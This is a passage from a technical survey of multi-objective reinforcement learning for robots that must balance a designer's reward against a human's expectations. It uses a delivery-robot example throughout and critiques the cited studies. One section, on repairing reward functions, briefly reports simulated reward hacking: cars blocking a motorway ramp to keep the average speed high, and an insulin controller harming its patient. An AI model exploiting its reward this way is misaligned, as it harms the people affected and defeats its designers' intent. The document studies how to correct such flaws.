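Another approach is to train a single network that takes the weights as an input, so that changing the weights changes the robot's behaviour. A weighted sum works poorly here because the best policy jumps from corner to corner as the weights change. For the delivery robot, fast-wide is the best policy for every human weight between about 0.123 and 0.5.

Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, use a smooth version of the Tchebycheff function. If the ideal pair of returns is (D*, H*), a policy with returns (D, H) scores

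−τ · log( exp(w_D(D* − D)/τ) + exp(w_H(H* − H)/τ) ),

where τ is a small positive number that controls the smoothing. As τ approaches 0, only the larger weighted shortfall from the ideal counts. The delivery robot's ideal pair is (20, 5.5). With equal weights and τ close to 0, the best policy always goes wide and drives politely in the hall about 18.5% of the time. This earns (19.185, 4.685), which is 0.815 below the ideal for each party. Changing the weights slides the robot along the front, including the points between the corners.

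Kubo and colleagues prove that each pair of positive weights selects exactly one Pareto-optimal pair of returns, that this pair changes continuously with the weights, and that some weights select every point on the front. Their algorithm reaches the selected point in repeated rounds. In each round, it computes how much the score would rise if each return rose slightly, and uses these rates as weights for an ordinary reward function. It then updates the policy by

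new π(a | s) ∝ old π(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a)/α),

where Q(s, a) is the long-term value of action a under the weighted reward, with a penalty for moving away from the old policy, and α sets the strength of that penalty. After k rounds, the gap to the best score is at most a constant divided by k.

The proofs cover problems with finitely many states and actions, known dynamics and some chance of starting in every state. They rely on a single occupancy measure, so they don't apply when the designer and the human disagree about the dynamics. Kubo and colleagues offer no theory for the neural-network version. In tests on eight tasks with discrete actions, it had an average hypervolume rank of 1.75 among six methods, and the next best, a simpler version of the same method, averaged 3.00. It also had the best average rank on expected utility, 3.12 against 3.38 for PreCo, but the margins of error overlap.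 For continuous control, they tested only the simpler version because the full update was hard to run stably.

A network of this kind can also get a high hypervolume even if it often ignores the weights it is given. Researchers try many weights and pool the results, so the network only has to land near the front sometimes. GraphAllocBench notes that hypervolume does not measure the reliability of a single attempt, which an engineer needs when setting the weights once and deploying the robot. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* proposes measures based on rank correlation to address this gap.

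### Extracting a front after training

Often the designer has already trained a robot before anyone asks what the people around it want. Thakar, Dixit and Tumer (2026), in *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control*, build a front from policies that were each trained on one reward function. Their method, MAPEX, also uses the stored experience from training and the critics, which are networks that estimate how good each action is in the long run. It repeats four steps:

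1. Choose a large gap between two neighbouring policies on the current front.
2. Set the weights in proportion to the returns at the midpoint of the gap.
3. Draw stored experience from the two specialists in proportion to the weights.
4. Train a new policy to copy the stored actions, giving most influence to those that the critics rate above the new policy's own choices under the weighted reward.

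The weights in step 2 depend on the rewards' units and zero points. For the delivery robot, the midpoint between fast-short and polite-wide is (19.185, 2.75), so the human's weight is about 0.143 times the designer's. Fast-wide is optimal only when this ratio is above 0.14, so even an exact solver would only just find it. The corner search does not have this problem.

Extraction takes few simulator samples once the specialists are trained. On a one-legged hopping robot, MAPEX needed about 100 samples to reach hypervolumes that took a competing method, MOPDERL, about 100,000. That is 0.1% as many, although the paper's abstract gives 0.001%. The comparison excludes the 2 to 4 million frames used to train the specialists, and it appears to exclude testing too. MAPEX runs each new policy for five episodes of up to 750 frames to place it on the front, which could add 4.5 million frames over the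 full 1,200 rounds.

When all methods trained from scratch with the same budget, MAPEX had the highest hypervolume on none of five tasks and the lowest on three. On the walker it scored 3.09 million, compared with 6.52 million for MORL/D, a method that trains on several weighted sums and shares experience between them. Thakar and colleagues acknowledge that MAPEX can't discover behaviour missing from the stored experience. It may also do badly when the specialists behave very differently, because a policy that blends walking and crawling may do neither well. A robot trained only for speed may have no experience of slowing down to let people pass, so the engineer would still need a specialist trained on the human's reward model.

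### Learning under a safety bound

None of these four methods enforces a safety bound during training. In *Safe Explicable Policy Search*, Hanni and colleagues learn a single policy that maximises an explicability score under fixed limits on the designer's return and on safety costs. They combine Gong and Zhang's earlier method with constrained policy optimisation, which improves a policy in small steps and uses estimates of the constraints to choose each step. They aim to limit risk both during and after training.

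One approach avoids working with two sets of dynamics by folding the human's beliefs about the dynamics into a surrogate reward, which is assumed to be given. The robot then learns in one environment, and her beliefs affect only the reward it receives there. This makes learning practical, but the surrogate return may not equal the return in her own model. In the go-or-wait example, always waiting is worth 1 in the human's model but would be worth 10 if the robot received her reward for each wait under the designer's dynamics.

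The guarantees are also weaker than those of the exact search, because the limits hold only on average. Hanni and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks with hazards, and on a UR5 robot arm. Neither has a known Pareto set, so these tests can't show how much explicability the learned policy lost unnecessarily.

An engineer who wants more than one policy could repeat the training with different minimums for the designer's return and delete the dominated results. If each run were solved exactly, this could even find unsupported policies. But a learner that improves its policy in small steps can stop at a local optimum, so a policy that none of the other results dominates may still not be Pareto-optimal.

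## Estimating the human's reward model and the effect of errors

The searches need the human's reward for every action and, when she sees the world differently, her beliefs about the dynamics. Hanni and colleagues assume the robot already has both. They suggest that experts could supply this information, or that the robot could learn it from human feedback.

An expert can write down the human's model, which in the cliff world is a short list of penalties and slip probabilities. This works if the expert knows what people misunderstand. Sreedharan and colleagues describe replacing the model with a program that learns to predict how people would label a plan.

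The most common method is to show people two behaviours and ask which they prefer. To turn the answers into rewards, a program needs a model of how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of picking the first behaviour is

P(first over second) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(J₁ − J₂))),

where J₁ and J₂ are the two returns under the person's reward function. The program looks for the reward function that makes the actual answers most probable.

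Suppose the delivery robot's engineer knows all the human's rewards except the one for going wide. The human's returns for fast-wide and fast-short differ by 0.9 times that reward. If the human picks fast-wide nine times out of ten, the estimate is ln 9 / 0.9, or about 2.4. With a true reward of 5, the human would pick fast-wide 98.9% of the time, so all ten answers would probably be fast-wide. No finite estimate would then fit best, because a higher one would always fit better. A few comparisons can therefore show which route the human prefers but not how strongly.

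### Explicable Policy Search

Gong and Zhang ask people which behaviour they expected more, not which they would like more. Written out, the weighted objective of their method, Explicable Policy Search, is

designer's return − λ · KL(robot's runs ‖ runs the human expects),

where λ is the reconciliation factor and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The probability the human gives to a run is a product over its steps. Each step contributes the chance that the robot picks the action and the chance that the action has the result it had. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each step gets its own score:

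u = log π_H(a | s) + log T_H(s′ | s, a).

Here π_H is the policy she expects and T_H is her version of the dynamics. Gong and Zhang call u the surrogate reward and fit it to people's answers with the Bradley–Terry model. The robot then learns by trial and error from

designer's reward + λ · (u + entropy of the dynamics + entropy of the policy).

Entropy measures unpredictability, so the dynamics term rewards the robot for going where chance decides the outcome, which is an odd incentive for a robot that works near people. The term does this because the robot's choice of action matters less there and the human is less likely to notice a difference.

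Gong and Zhang introduced the surrogate because they consider it impractical to learn the human's beliefs and rewards separately. But the two can't be distinguished from the surrogate alone. Suppose the human thinks the robot has a 90% chance of trying a move and a 50% chance of completing it. The completed move scores log 0.45, and a move with those chances reversed gets the same score. This doesn't matter for the weighted objective, which uses only the product. But the exact search requires her rewards and her dynamics separately, so it can't use u.

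Gong and Zhang tested the method on four maps with simulated humans who shared the designer's reward but had false beliefs about the dynamics. On two maps, the humans thought the robot was likely to fall into a pit if it went near. On the other two, they expected it to slip on ice and cope well with sand, when in fact it was good on ice. The average designer's returns were:

| Map | Explicable Policy Search | Designer's reward only | Human feedback only | Policy shaping |
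|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pit | 95.5 | 97.5 | 74.5 | 93.9 |
| Second pit | 94.1 | 95.7 | 23.3 | 95.6 |
| Robot gets stuck in sand | 96.8 | 94.5 | −50.8 | −178.8 |
| Sand is only costly | 92.4 | 93.3 | 26.5 | 90.1 |

Policy shaping learns one policy from each source and multiplies their action probabilities. Explicable Policy Search detoured around the pits and lost about 2 points by doing so. Its policy departed from the human's expectations where sand would have trapped the robot and matched them where sand only reduced the reward. However, Gong and Zhang tuned λ by hand, so these choices are partly due to their tuning. They also report explicability scores as high as 94.87, which can't be negated KL divergences because those never exceed 0.

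In a driving study, the car in front brakes suddenly on a sleety road. Of 14 participants, 12 expected the robot's car to slow down effectively when it braked, despite the slippery road. After learning from their comparisons, the car braked first and then changed lanes. A car trained only on the designer's reward swerved immediately, and one trained only on human feedback braked in its lane and came dangerously close to the car ahead. Eleven new participants gave the three cars average ratings of 7.6, 5.0 and 5.9 out of 10, in that order. A statistical test found a difference among the three (p = 0.037), but it treated the 33 ratings as independent even though each person gave three. It also doesn't show whether the gap between 7.6 and 5.9 was more than chance.

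### Mistaking beliefs for preferences

A program that tries to learn only the human's rewards has to account for how her beliefs affect her behavior. If she avoids a safe shortcut because she thinks it is dangerous, a program that assumes she knows the true dynamics may conclude that she likes long routes. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, showed that ignoring such beliefs can produce estimates opposite to what the person wants.

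In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) tested whether beliefs about dynamics change people's feedback. In a randomised trial, 211 people helped a game character called Elfie plan a route past holes to a cookie. Everyone had the same goal, but some read that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery near the edges. They then chose between routes, dragged points on a route to correct it, and placed obstacles to make Elfie replan. The instructions changed how risky the edges seemed to people, and this predicted their feedback. The result held for all three kinds of feedback and on both icy and grassy maps.

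Participants judged plans without seeing Elfie carry them out, so they had to rely on their beliefs about what would happen. Showing people completed runs might weaken the effect. Nearly all the participants also came from one university.

One remedy is to learn the human's beliefs about the dynamics before inferring the reward. The experiments in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) used demonstrations from users whose beliefs about the dynamics were mistaken. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations, failed on this data but succeeded once the program had learned the users' beliefs and taken them into account.

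Another remedy is to represent the person's beliefs with a separate term. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) model how people choose between short clips of behaviour. Their model scores a clip by the rewards in it plus V, the value the person expects to follow from its last state. In their example, a robot has to reach a treasure, and the person wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings it back on the right, near the treasure. She therefore prefers a clip that moves left. A program that assumes she knows how the grid works would infer that she likes the left side for its own sake. With the separate term, her false belief raises V on the left, and the reward function stays correct.

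Marklund and Van Roy prove that the recovered reward function ranks possible futures as the person does. The proof assumes that some reward function describes her preferences and that she judges every clip by imagining the same way of continuing, in which early events have no lasting effect. The method also works for people who judge only the clip itself.

### The rational observer

Even a correct reward function predicts the human's expectations only if they follow it. Hanni and colleagues assume a rational observer, who always expects behavior with a higher return under her model. Gong and Zhang assume a noisily rational observer, who usually does. In the delivery example, if the same exponential formula is extended to four options, a noisily rational observer would expect polite-wide with probability 72%, fast-wide with 27%, and the other two with a combined 1%.

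A 2011 study cited by Shaheen and colleagues provides some evidence for this. People in the study interpreted inefficient actions as rational plans based on a mistaken picture of the environment, not as random errors. The driving study is also consistent with this, because expecting a car to brake is reasonable if you believe the brakes will work. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018) similarly defines an explicable plan as one whose cost in the human's model is close to the minimum.

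People also depart from noisy rationality in systematic ways. Shaheen and colleagues cite work showing that standard models treat similar routes as separate choices, whereas people see them as one. If an engineer listed ten almost identical wide routes, a noisily rational model would multiply the odds of going wide by ten. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) approximates biased behaviour as noisy rationality, but a single noise setting can't correct this kind of error.

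Return also doesn't reflect familiarity. Two corridors of the same length give the same return, but someone who has only seen the robot use the left one will be surprised when it uses the right. People's expectations also change as they watch the robot. The method in *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) updates its model of the human after each observation. Gong and Zhang keep their model fixed, which they consider reasonable for ingrained biases but not for people who merely lack information.

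### One wrong reward in the delivery example

Suppose the human's true reward for the wide path is −1, not 5. Perhaps it takes the robot past the corner where she makes phone calls. From the hall, the returns are:

| Policy | Designer's return | Human's return, as estimated | Human's true return |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast-short | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| polite-short | 19 | 1 | 1 |
| fast-wide | 19.37 | 4.5 | −0.9 |
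| polite-wide | 18.37 | 5.5 | 0.1 |

The true Pareto set consists of fast-short and polite-short. With the wrong estimate, the search keeps two dominated policies, fast-wide and polite-wide, and discards polite-short.

The error is worse under a safety bound. At δ = 0.92, the exact search returns only fast-wide, the worst of the three permitted policies for the human, when it should have returned polite-short. The designer still gets the guaranteed 92%, because the bound depends only on the designer's model, and only the human is worse off.

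An error in the estimated reward for going wide doesn't always change the Pareto set. Fast-wide dominates polite-short whenever 0.9 times that reward is at least 1, so the Pareto set among deterministic policies is the same for any true reward above about 1.11. An estimate of 5 gives the right set whether the true reward is 1.2 or 50. If the true reward is between 0 and 1.11, all four policies are Pareto-optimal, so a search using that estimate misses polite-short but keeps no dominated policies. The size of the reward still matters when choosing a policy by weights, because going wide becomes worthwhile at a weight of 0.7 divided by the reward.

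An engineer can check how much error in the estimated rewards would change a decision. If each of the human's four rewards may be wrong by up to ε, the estimated gap between her returns for fast-wide and polite-short may be wrong by up to 3.8ε, with 2ε from the hall rewards and 1.8ε from the room rewards. The estimated gap is 3.5, so polite-short can be safely discarded if ε is below about 0.92.

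The reward estimated from comparisons can have the wrong sign by chance. With a true reward of −1, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the human would still pick fast-wide over fast-short 29% of the time. A majority of ten answers would then favour fast-wide in about 4% of cases. More answers would reduce this risk, but they wouldn't correct a mistake caused by her beliefs about the dynamics.

### What comparisons can guarantee

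Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, ask a teacher to compare runs under stated weights, such as 70% for speed and 30% for courtesy. They prove that comparisons under all possible weights can recover a convex Pareto front. Comparisons on one objective at a time can recover any front, including its unsupported policies. Weights of zero again allow policies that are only weakly Pareto-optimal. The proofs assume a teacher who can consistently compare any two runs under any weights. In the experiments, the teacher was a program that had access to the true rewards.

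People may not be able to answer such questions. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, don't state any weights and let the person say that two runs are incomparable. Let d₁ and d₂ be the differences between the runs on two objectives. Each possible answer gets a score:

- first run better: (d₁ + d₂)/2
- second run better: −(d₁ + d₂)/2
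- equally good: α
- incomparable: κ·|d₁ − d₂|/√2 + β

The probability of each answer is proportional to the exponential of its score. The parameters α and β set how readily the person judges runs equal or incomparable, and κ sets her sensitivity to conflict between the objectives.

With two objectives, sufficiently varied comparisons and rewards that are linear in known features, unlimited data determine the sum of the two returns, but not which objective is which or the scale of the difference between them. The scale is undetermined because a larger difference with a smaller κ produces the same answers, so the program has to fix κ in advance. If that value is at least the true one, the learned difference is the true difference multiplied by some c of at most 1.

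Drago and colleagues prove that any policy that maximises a weighted sum of the two learned rewards also maximises a weighted sum of the true ones. When c is below 1, the weights on the true rewards are positive, so the policy is Pareto-optimal. The converse does not hold, so the program can miss Pareto-optimal policies. Suppose one person judges the delivery robot on both speed and courtesy, with the returns from our example, and c is 0.5. Fast-short's returns of (20, 0) become (15, 5), and fast-wide's become about (15.65, 8.22). Fast-short now appears to be dominated by fast-wide, so the program drops it, even though it is the best policy for speed. The program keeps fast-wide and polite-wide, which are both Pareto-optimal. An engineer who knows one of the two reward functions should be able to use it to work out the missing scale.

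Training is also harder because, as Drago and colleagues prove, no model that handles incomparable answers sensibly has a convex loss, so ordinary training can stop at a local optimum. Their error bound for such an optimum has one part that shrinks as the number of comparisons grows and another that does not, which is proportional to the share of incomparable answers. They give a method that finds the global optimum for two objectives. With three or more objectives, infinitely many reward functions can fit the same answers.

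These guarantees don't cover mistaken beliefs about the dynamics. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies the related problem of how errors in a dynamics model affect the learned reward.

### Repairing the designer's reward

Instead of learning the human's reward function from nothing, a program can start from the designer's. The method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* treats the designer's function as a flawed guess at what people want and adds a learned correction g:

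repaired reward = designer's reward + g.

In each round, the program trains a policy on the current repaired reward, a person compares that policy's runs with those of a reference policy, and the program refits g. The refitting is designed to avoid changing the rewards of runs that the designer's function already ranked correctly. Where the ranking was wrong, it favors lowering the reward of the rejected run, because reward hacking usually exploits rewards that are too high.

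Suppose the delivery robot's reference policy is polite-wide. The human prefers it to fast-short, the designer's optimum, so the correction has to lower fast-short's return by more than 1.63. A single comparison isn't enough to tell whether the human objects to what the robot does in the hall or in the room. If the program lowers the reward for driving fast by 2, polite-short becomes the best policy, with a return of 19. The next comparison then has to correct the reward in the room.

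Tests of the method used four simulated problems with known flaws in the reward. In one, self-driving cars blocked a motorway ramp to keep the average speed high. In another, a program that dosed insulin saved money but harmed the patient. The other two involved pandemic lockdowns and watering tomatoes. After two updates, repairing the reward worked better than every alternative on three problems and matched the best one on traffic. The alternatives included learning a reward function from scratch and other ways of correcting the designer's reward function. But a program generated the preferences from the true reward, and each method was run with only three random seeds. On the insulin problem, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse.

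The paper also proves that, once the learned policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes noiseless answers, but the answers in the experiments were noisy. A separate bound on the total loss during learning applies to a version with extra exploration, which the experiments didn't use.

Repair produces a single reward function, so there is no longer a Pareto front. Repair is appropriate when the designer's reward is a mistake. If fast delivery is a real goal that competes with courtesy, the engineer needs to keep both reward functions.

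### Expectation alignment

Mechergui and Sreedharan treat the designer's reward as evidence of what its author expected. They assume that the author wants the robot to visit some states and avoid others, and chose a reward function whose optimal policies do this in her own model of the task. The program reasons backwards from that choice:

1. In the author's model, list the states that no optimal policy visits. Any forbidden state must be on this list.
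2. List the states that every optimal policy visits. Any required state must be on this one.
3. Using the true dynamics, look for a policy that avoids everything on the first list and visits everything on the second.
4. If there is none, ask the author about the states that stand in the way, update the lists and try again.

The linear programme in step 3, as published, requires only that the robot's visits to each goal state be at least zero, which every policy satisfies. An engineer would need to set a small positive minimum instead.

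Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method on five kinds of grid world with up to 144 cells. It required between 1.4 and 14.25 questions on average, depending on the problem, and took less than four minutes. They compared it with a simplified version of inverse reward design, which uses the written reward as evidence about one true reward function. That method used no questions, and its policies violated between about 1 and 6 expectations on average. A third method, which also uses questions, solved none of the problems within 30 minutes.

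Unlike reward repair, expectation alignment needs the reward's author's model of the dynamics. It is useful when the author misunderstands how the world works, but it can't resolve a difference in preferences between two people. In the delivery example, everyone agrees on the dynamics, so the designer's optimal policy already satisfies both lists. The program would return fast-short without asking any questions, and the preferences of the person at the desk, who didn't write the reward, would not affect the result.

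## Choosing one policy from the set

Starting from the hall, three of the delivery robot's policies are Pareto-optimal: fast-short (20, 0), fast-wide (19.37, 4.5) and polite-wide (18.37, 5.5). The robot can run only one, so someone has to decide how much of the designer's return to give up for the human's. An engineer can write that decision as a rule. If part of the conflict comes from a mistaken belief, the engineer can also correct the belief, which leaves less to decide.

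### Weighted sums and their units

Maximizing a weighted sum selects fast-short when the human's weight is below about 0.123, fast-wide when it is between that and 0.5, and polite-wide when it is above 0.5. Harsanyi's theorem justifies using some weighted sum when the parties have the same beliefs, but it doesn't determine the weights.

The choice also depends on the units. If the human's rewards were ten times larger, the Pareto set would be the same, but the two thresholds would fall to about 0.014 and 0.091, and an engineer who kept her weight at 0.3 would get polite-wide instead of fast-wide. Even equal weights aren't neutral, because nobody knows whether a point of delivery speed is worth a point of courtesy.

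One remedy is to rescale each return so that the worst policy in the Pareto set scores 0 and the best scores 1. *Design and Evaluation of Adverb Palette* (Shaikh and Goodrich, 2017) does this for robot paths. Fast-wide then scores (0.61, 0.82), and the thresholds are about 0.32 and 0.77 in any units. But the thresholds now depend on which policies are in the set. Adding a very slow policy with returns of (10, 5.6) would stretch the designer's range from 1.63 to 10, so each point of the designer's return would count for much less. At equal weights, the choice would switch from fast-wide to polite-wide, even though the new policy scores far below both.

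### A limit on the designer's loss

A safety bound doesn't require the two parties' rewards to be on a common scale, because multiplying either party's rewards by a positive number doesn't change which policies meet the bound or which of those the human prefers. If the bound applies only from the hall, the human's best permitted policy is polite-wide for δ up to 0.9185, fast-wide from there to 0.9685, and fast-short above that.

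Hanni and colleagues leave the choice of δ to the designer's experience but suggest a way to estimate it. In their small cliff world, the route along the edge earns 94 under the designer's reward, and the longest detour that avoids the cliff earns 90. Unsafe behaviour earns far less than the detour, so they propose starting with 90/94, or about 0.957, and adjusting from there.

Their tests suggest that a bound of 0.957 is too strict. It ignores discounting, which matters because a detour delays the reward of 100 at the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two routes would earn about 88.3 and 80.9, a ratio of 0.92. In the tests, even a bound of 0.93 admitted only policies that were optimal for the designer, so a bound of 0.957 would have ruled out the detour it was based on.

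The estimate also suits a narrower problem than the delivery robot's. All four of the robot's policies are safe, and the designer loses the most reward under polite-wide, so the estimate would be 18.37/20 and the rule would pick polite-wide. The human gets her favourite policy whenever it is safe, however slow it is. That is reasonable if δ stands for safety, but it isn't a compromise between speed and courtesy.

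A designer who has already computed the front doesn't have to choose δ in the abstract. Moving from fast-short to fast-wide lowers the designer's return by about 3% of the optimum and raises the human's by 4.5. Moving on to polite-wide lowers the designer's return by another 5% and raises the human's by 1 more. A designer can judge these two trade-offs more easily than the difference between a δ of 0.92 and one of 0.95.

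### The Nash product

Another rule multiplies the two parties' gains over a reference point. It takes its name from the mathematician John Nash, whose theory of bargaining uses what each party would get if they failed to agree. One simple reference point is the worst return that each party gets on the front, which is (18.37, 0) here:

- fast-short: (20 − 18.37) × (0 − 0) = 0
- fast-wide: (19.37 − 18.37) × (4.5 − 0) = 4.5
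- polite-wide: (18.37 − 18.37) × (5.5 − 0) = 0

We choose fast-wide because it has the largest product. Multiplying the human's rewards by ten would multiply every product by ten, so the ranking would stay the same.

The winner depends heavily on this reference point, though. The two ends of the front always score 0, so with three policies the middle one must win, however little either party gains from it. Polite-wide wins when scores are measured from (0, 0), with 101.0 against 87.2 for fast-wide, but fast-short wins when they are measured from (18.37, −8). The outcome without the robot is a more defensible reference point. If a human courier would be worth 15 to the designer and 3 to the person at the desk, polite-wide scores 3.37 × 2.5, or about 8.4, and beats fast-wide at about 6.6.

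| Rule | Choice | Choice if the human's rewards are ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, human's weight 0.3 | fast-wide | polite-wide |
| Rescaled sum, equal weights | fast-wide | fast-wide |
| Best for the human with δ = 0.95 from the hall | fast-wide | fast-wide |
| Nash product from the worst returns on the front | fast-wide | fast-wide |
| Nash product from (0, 0) | polite-wide | polite-wide |

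### What an increasing score guarantees

Polite-short could be discarded early because fast-wide scores higher under every strictly increasing score, meaning one that rises whenever one return rises and the other does not fall. Luo and Pappas prove that a policy with the highest such score is always Pareto-optimal. They also prove that the robot can achieve that policy's returns by mixing at most as many Pareto-optimal deterministic policies as there are objectives, which is two here. Their theorem concerns average rewards per step, but the argument uses only the polygon of returns, so it also covers discounted returns when both parties agree on the dynamics.

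A mixture can beat every deterministic policy. If the designer's reference point in the Nash product rises to 19, the best policy drives fast and goes wide about 79% of the time. It earns (19.5, 3.57) and has a Nash product of 1.79, compared with 1.67 for the deterministic fast-wide policy.

Nonlinear scores are useful when a loss isn't proportional to its cause. Luo and Pappas give the example of a device whose wear more than doubles when it transmits twice as often, so no fixed weight can account for the wear correctly. Ordinary dynamic programming can't maximise such a score, because the score of a total is not the sum of the scores of its steps. An engineer can instead compute the Pareto front first and then search along it for the policy with the highest score.

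A weighted sum with positive weights is strictly increasing in both returns, but not all the rules above are. The Nash product is strictly increasing only where both parties do better than the reference point, so fast-short, with (18.37, 0), scores 0 however much the designer gains. A safety bound gives no credit for exceeding it, so the engineer should break ties in the designer's favour. A bound that must hold in every state isn't a function of the two returns, which is how the exact search could return polite-short at δ = 0.94.

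When a rule leaves several policies, a secondary score can separate them. In the cliff worlds, Hanni and colleagues preferred policies with fewer turns. In the small world at δ = 0.90, this selected the one of three candidates worth most to the human beside the cliff. In the wumpus world, they used average distance from the monster to choose among 197 policies, so the choice depended mostly on a score that belongs to neither reward function.

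### Changing the human's model

The rules so far take the human's reward model as given. Suppose she values the wide way at 5 only because she thinks the robot might scrape her desk, and the engineer shows her that the robot's sensors prevent this. The wide way is then worth 0 to her, and only fast-short (20, 0) and polite-short (19, 1) remain Pareto-optimal. The most she can lose under fast-short falls from 5.5 to 1. She can still lose 1 because she likes courtesy in the hall, which the demonstration doesn't affect.

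Researchers call this approach model reconciliation. An explanation is a list of corrections to the human's model that makes the robot's plan optimal in her model too. A minimal explanation uses as few corrections as possible.

Explanations take time to give and to understand, so the robot may do better to explain a little and conform a little. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2019), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations for Human-Aware Planning*, describe a planner that chooses the plan and the explanation together. It minimises

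number of corrections + α · (cost of the plan − lowest possible cost),

provided that the plan is optimal in the human's corrected model. In their main example, a robot has to photograph a spot in a collapsed building, and its commander has a map from before the collapse. Rubble blocks the route that the commander expects. The robot's best route uses newly opened passages and takes three map corrections to justify. Another route takes only one correction, but the robot has to clear rubble on the way. A low α favours clearing the rubble, and a high α favours the best route.

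The planner searches through models, not just plans:

1. Start from the human's model with no corrections.
2. Find an optimal plan in the current model, and score it by the formula above.
3. Make each possible single correction, and treat the resulting models in the same way, those with the fewest corrections first.
4. Stop on reaching a model whose optimal plan is also optimal for the robot. Return the best-scoring plan and its corrections.

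The order of the search doesn't depend on α, so an engineer can run the search once and compare the results for different values of α. But each model the search visits requires solving a new planning problem. In tests on two standard domains, a faster approximate version took between 1 and 45 seconds when the models differed in two ways, and between 53 seconds and 93 minutes when they differed in ten.

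The weight α has the same weakness as the weights in a weighted sum, because it converts units of plan cost into numbers of corrections. On the maps in the user study below, the robot's optimal plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections. Balanced plans cost 8.5 and needed one correction, and fully explicable plans cost 16 and needed none. With these averages, an α above 0.5 selects the optimal plan, an α below about 0.13 selects the explicable plan, and values in between select the balanced plan. Chakraborti and colleagues leave the choice of α to the designer.

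### How people respond to explanations

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* reports two studies with the collapsed building. In one, 22 people played the robot and explained 12 plans to a teammate by correcting the teammate's outdated map. Twelve of them had to show that each plan was correct and optimal, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other ten were also told to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimal.

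In the other study, 27 people played the commander. Each saw 12 maps and judged whether the robot's plan was optimal. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. Those who asked usually judged the plan correctly, and most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown.

People asked for explanations less often when the plan was explicable, but they still asked about a third of the time, even though the plan was optimal on their own map. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to the scoring, which rewarded caution, and partly to the difficulty of working out the best route. People also failed to ask 20–25% of the time when the plan looked suboptimal to them. Balancing shortened the explanation, but people asked for one about as often as they did for the robot's optimal plans, since both kinds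 of plan looked wrong on their maps.

The comparison between types of plan rests on little data. The 2019 analysis compared them on two maps, with 13 responses to explicable plans and 12 to balanced ones. The totals are also hard to reconcile. If 27 people each judged 12 maps, there would be 324 responses, but both papers report 382.

### Who should choose

The best argument for letting the designer choose is that the designer usually knows more about the dangers. The person waiting for the box can't tell whether the cup is full, and she would choose the risky spot. But designers also have their own interests, and a reward function can serve those at the user's expense.

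The user, on the other hand, has to live with the robot's behaviour and knows best how much it bothers her. In the commander study, participants fell into two groups, one much more willing to ask for explanations than the other, so Chakraborti and colleagues recommend learning α for each person. But a user can be wrong about the risks, and an office robot has many users. Someone who sits far from its route could choose fast-short at the expense of everyone who sits beside it.

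The designer and the user can share the decision if the designer sets a limit on the loss and the user picks from the Pareto-optimal policies within it. If the hall sets a bound of 0.90, the user can choose among all three policies. At 0.95 she can choose fast-short or fast-wide, and at 0.97 only fast-short remains. To offer this choice, the engineer needs the Pareto front for both returns, because ranking policies by the human's values alone would mean assuming that she wants as much as the bound allows.

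Shaikh and Goodrich built four interfaces for making such choices. A robot had to cross a map with obstacles and enemies, and users traded off speed, stealth and safety. They could mix colours on a palette, move three sliders, point to a spot in a coloured triangle, or draw a route. In the first three interfaces, a program treated the user's mixture as a direction and picked the Pareto-optimal path whose rescaled scores pointed closest to that direction. With this method, a courtesy slider for the delivery robot would select fast-short below about 33%, fast-wide from there to 75%, and polite-wide above that. Unlike a weighted sum, the method can select any Pareto-optimal policy, including the unsupported ones.

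In the study, 24 people, nearly all students, used the interfaces to carry out written commands such as taking a quick and safe path. The palette, the sliders and the triangle were at least 90% accurate, with no significant difference among them. Drawing a route was less accurate and much slower. People found the triangle harder to use than the palette or the sliders, and liked the palette best.

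Shaikh and Goodrich measured accuracy by the cosine of the angle between the requested mixture and the chosen one, which is a lenient measure. Someone asked to weigh two goals equally who gave one of them 74% of the weight would still score 90%. The participants were also working from priorities given to them, so the study shows that people can express a trade-off with these tools, but not that they end up with the one they would want for themselves.

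Telling people about the designer's goal may even make them less likely to pursue their own. Caglar, Sreedharan and Vered (2025), in *Who Am I Dealing With?*, asked 120 online workers to choose routes for robots. The robot always recommended a route past advertisements, and each advertisement took the worker an extra four seconds to view. Workers received fixed pay, so it was in their interest to avoid the advertisements. One group got no explanation, and another learned only why the route suited the robot, for example that the robot was too wide for a gap on another route. A third group also learned that the designer had arranged the scene to make the robot pass the advertisements.

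When there were two routes, the group that heard only about the robot chose the one without advertisements 55.8% of the time. The group that also heard about the designer's goal chose it only 18.3% of the time, less often than either of the other two groups. With a third route that the robot couldn't get through, the figures were 35% and 9.2%. Yet the group that knew the designer's goal trusted the designer most, with an average rating of 0.77, against 0.71 for the group that heard only about the robot and 0.65 for the group that got no explanation.

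Participants' comments suggest that many understood the goal and took it as an instruction. One worried that avoiding the advertisements would mean "failing the brief". Caglar and colleagues also think that losing a few seconds mattered too little to make people resist. Paid workers may be especially inclined to do what a designer seems to want, but an employee who shares an office with a company's robot is in a similar position. An interface that shows her the designer's goal should also make clear that she is free to choose against it.
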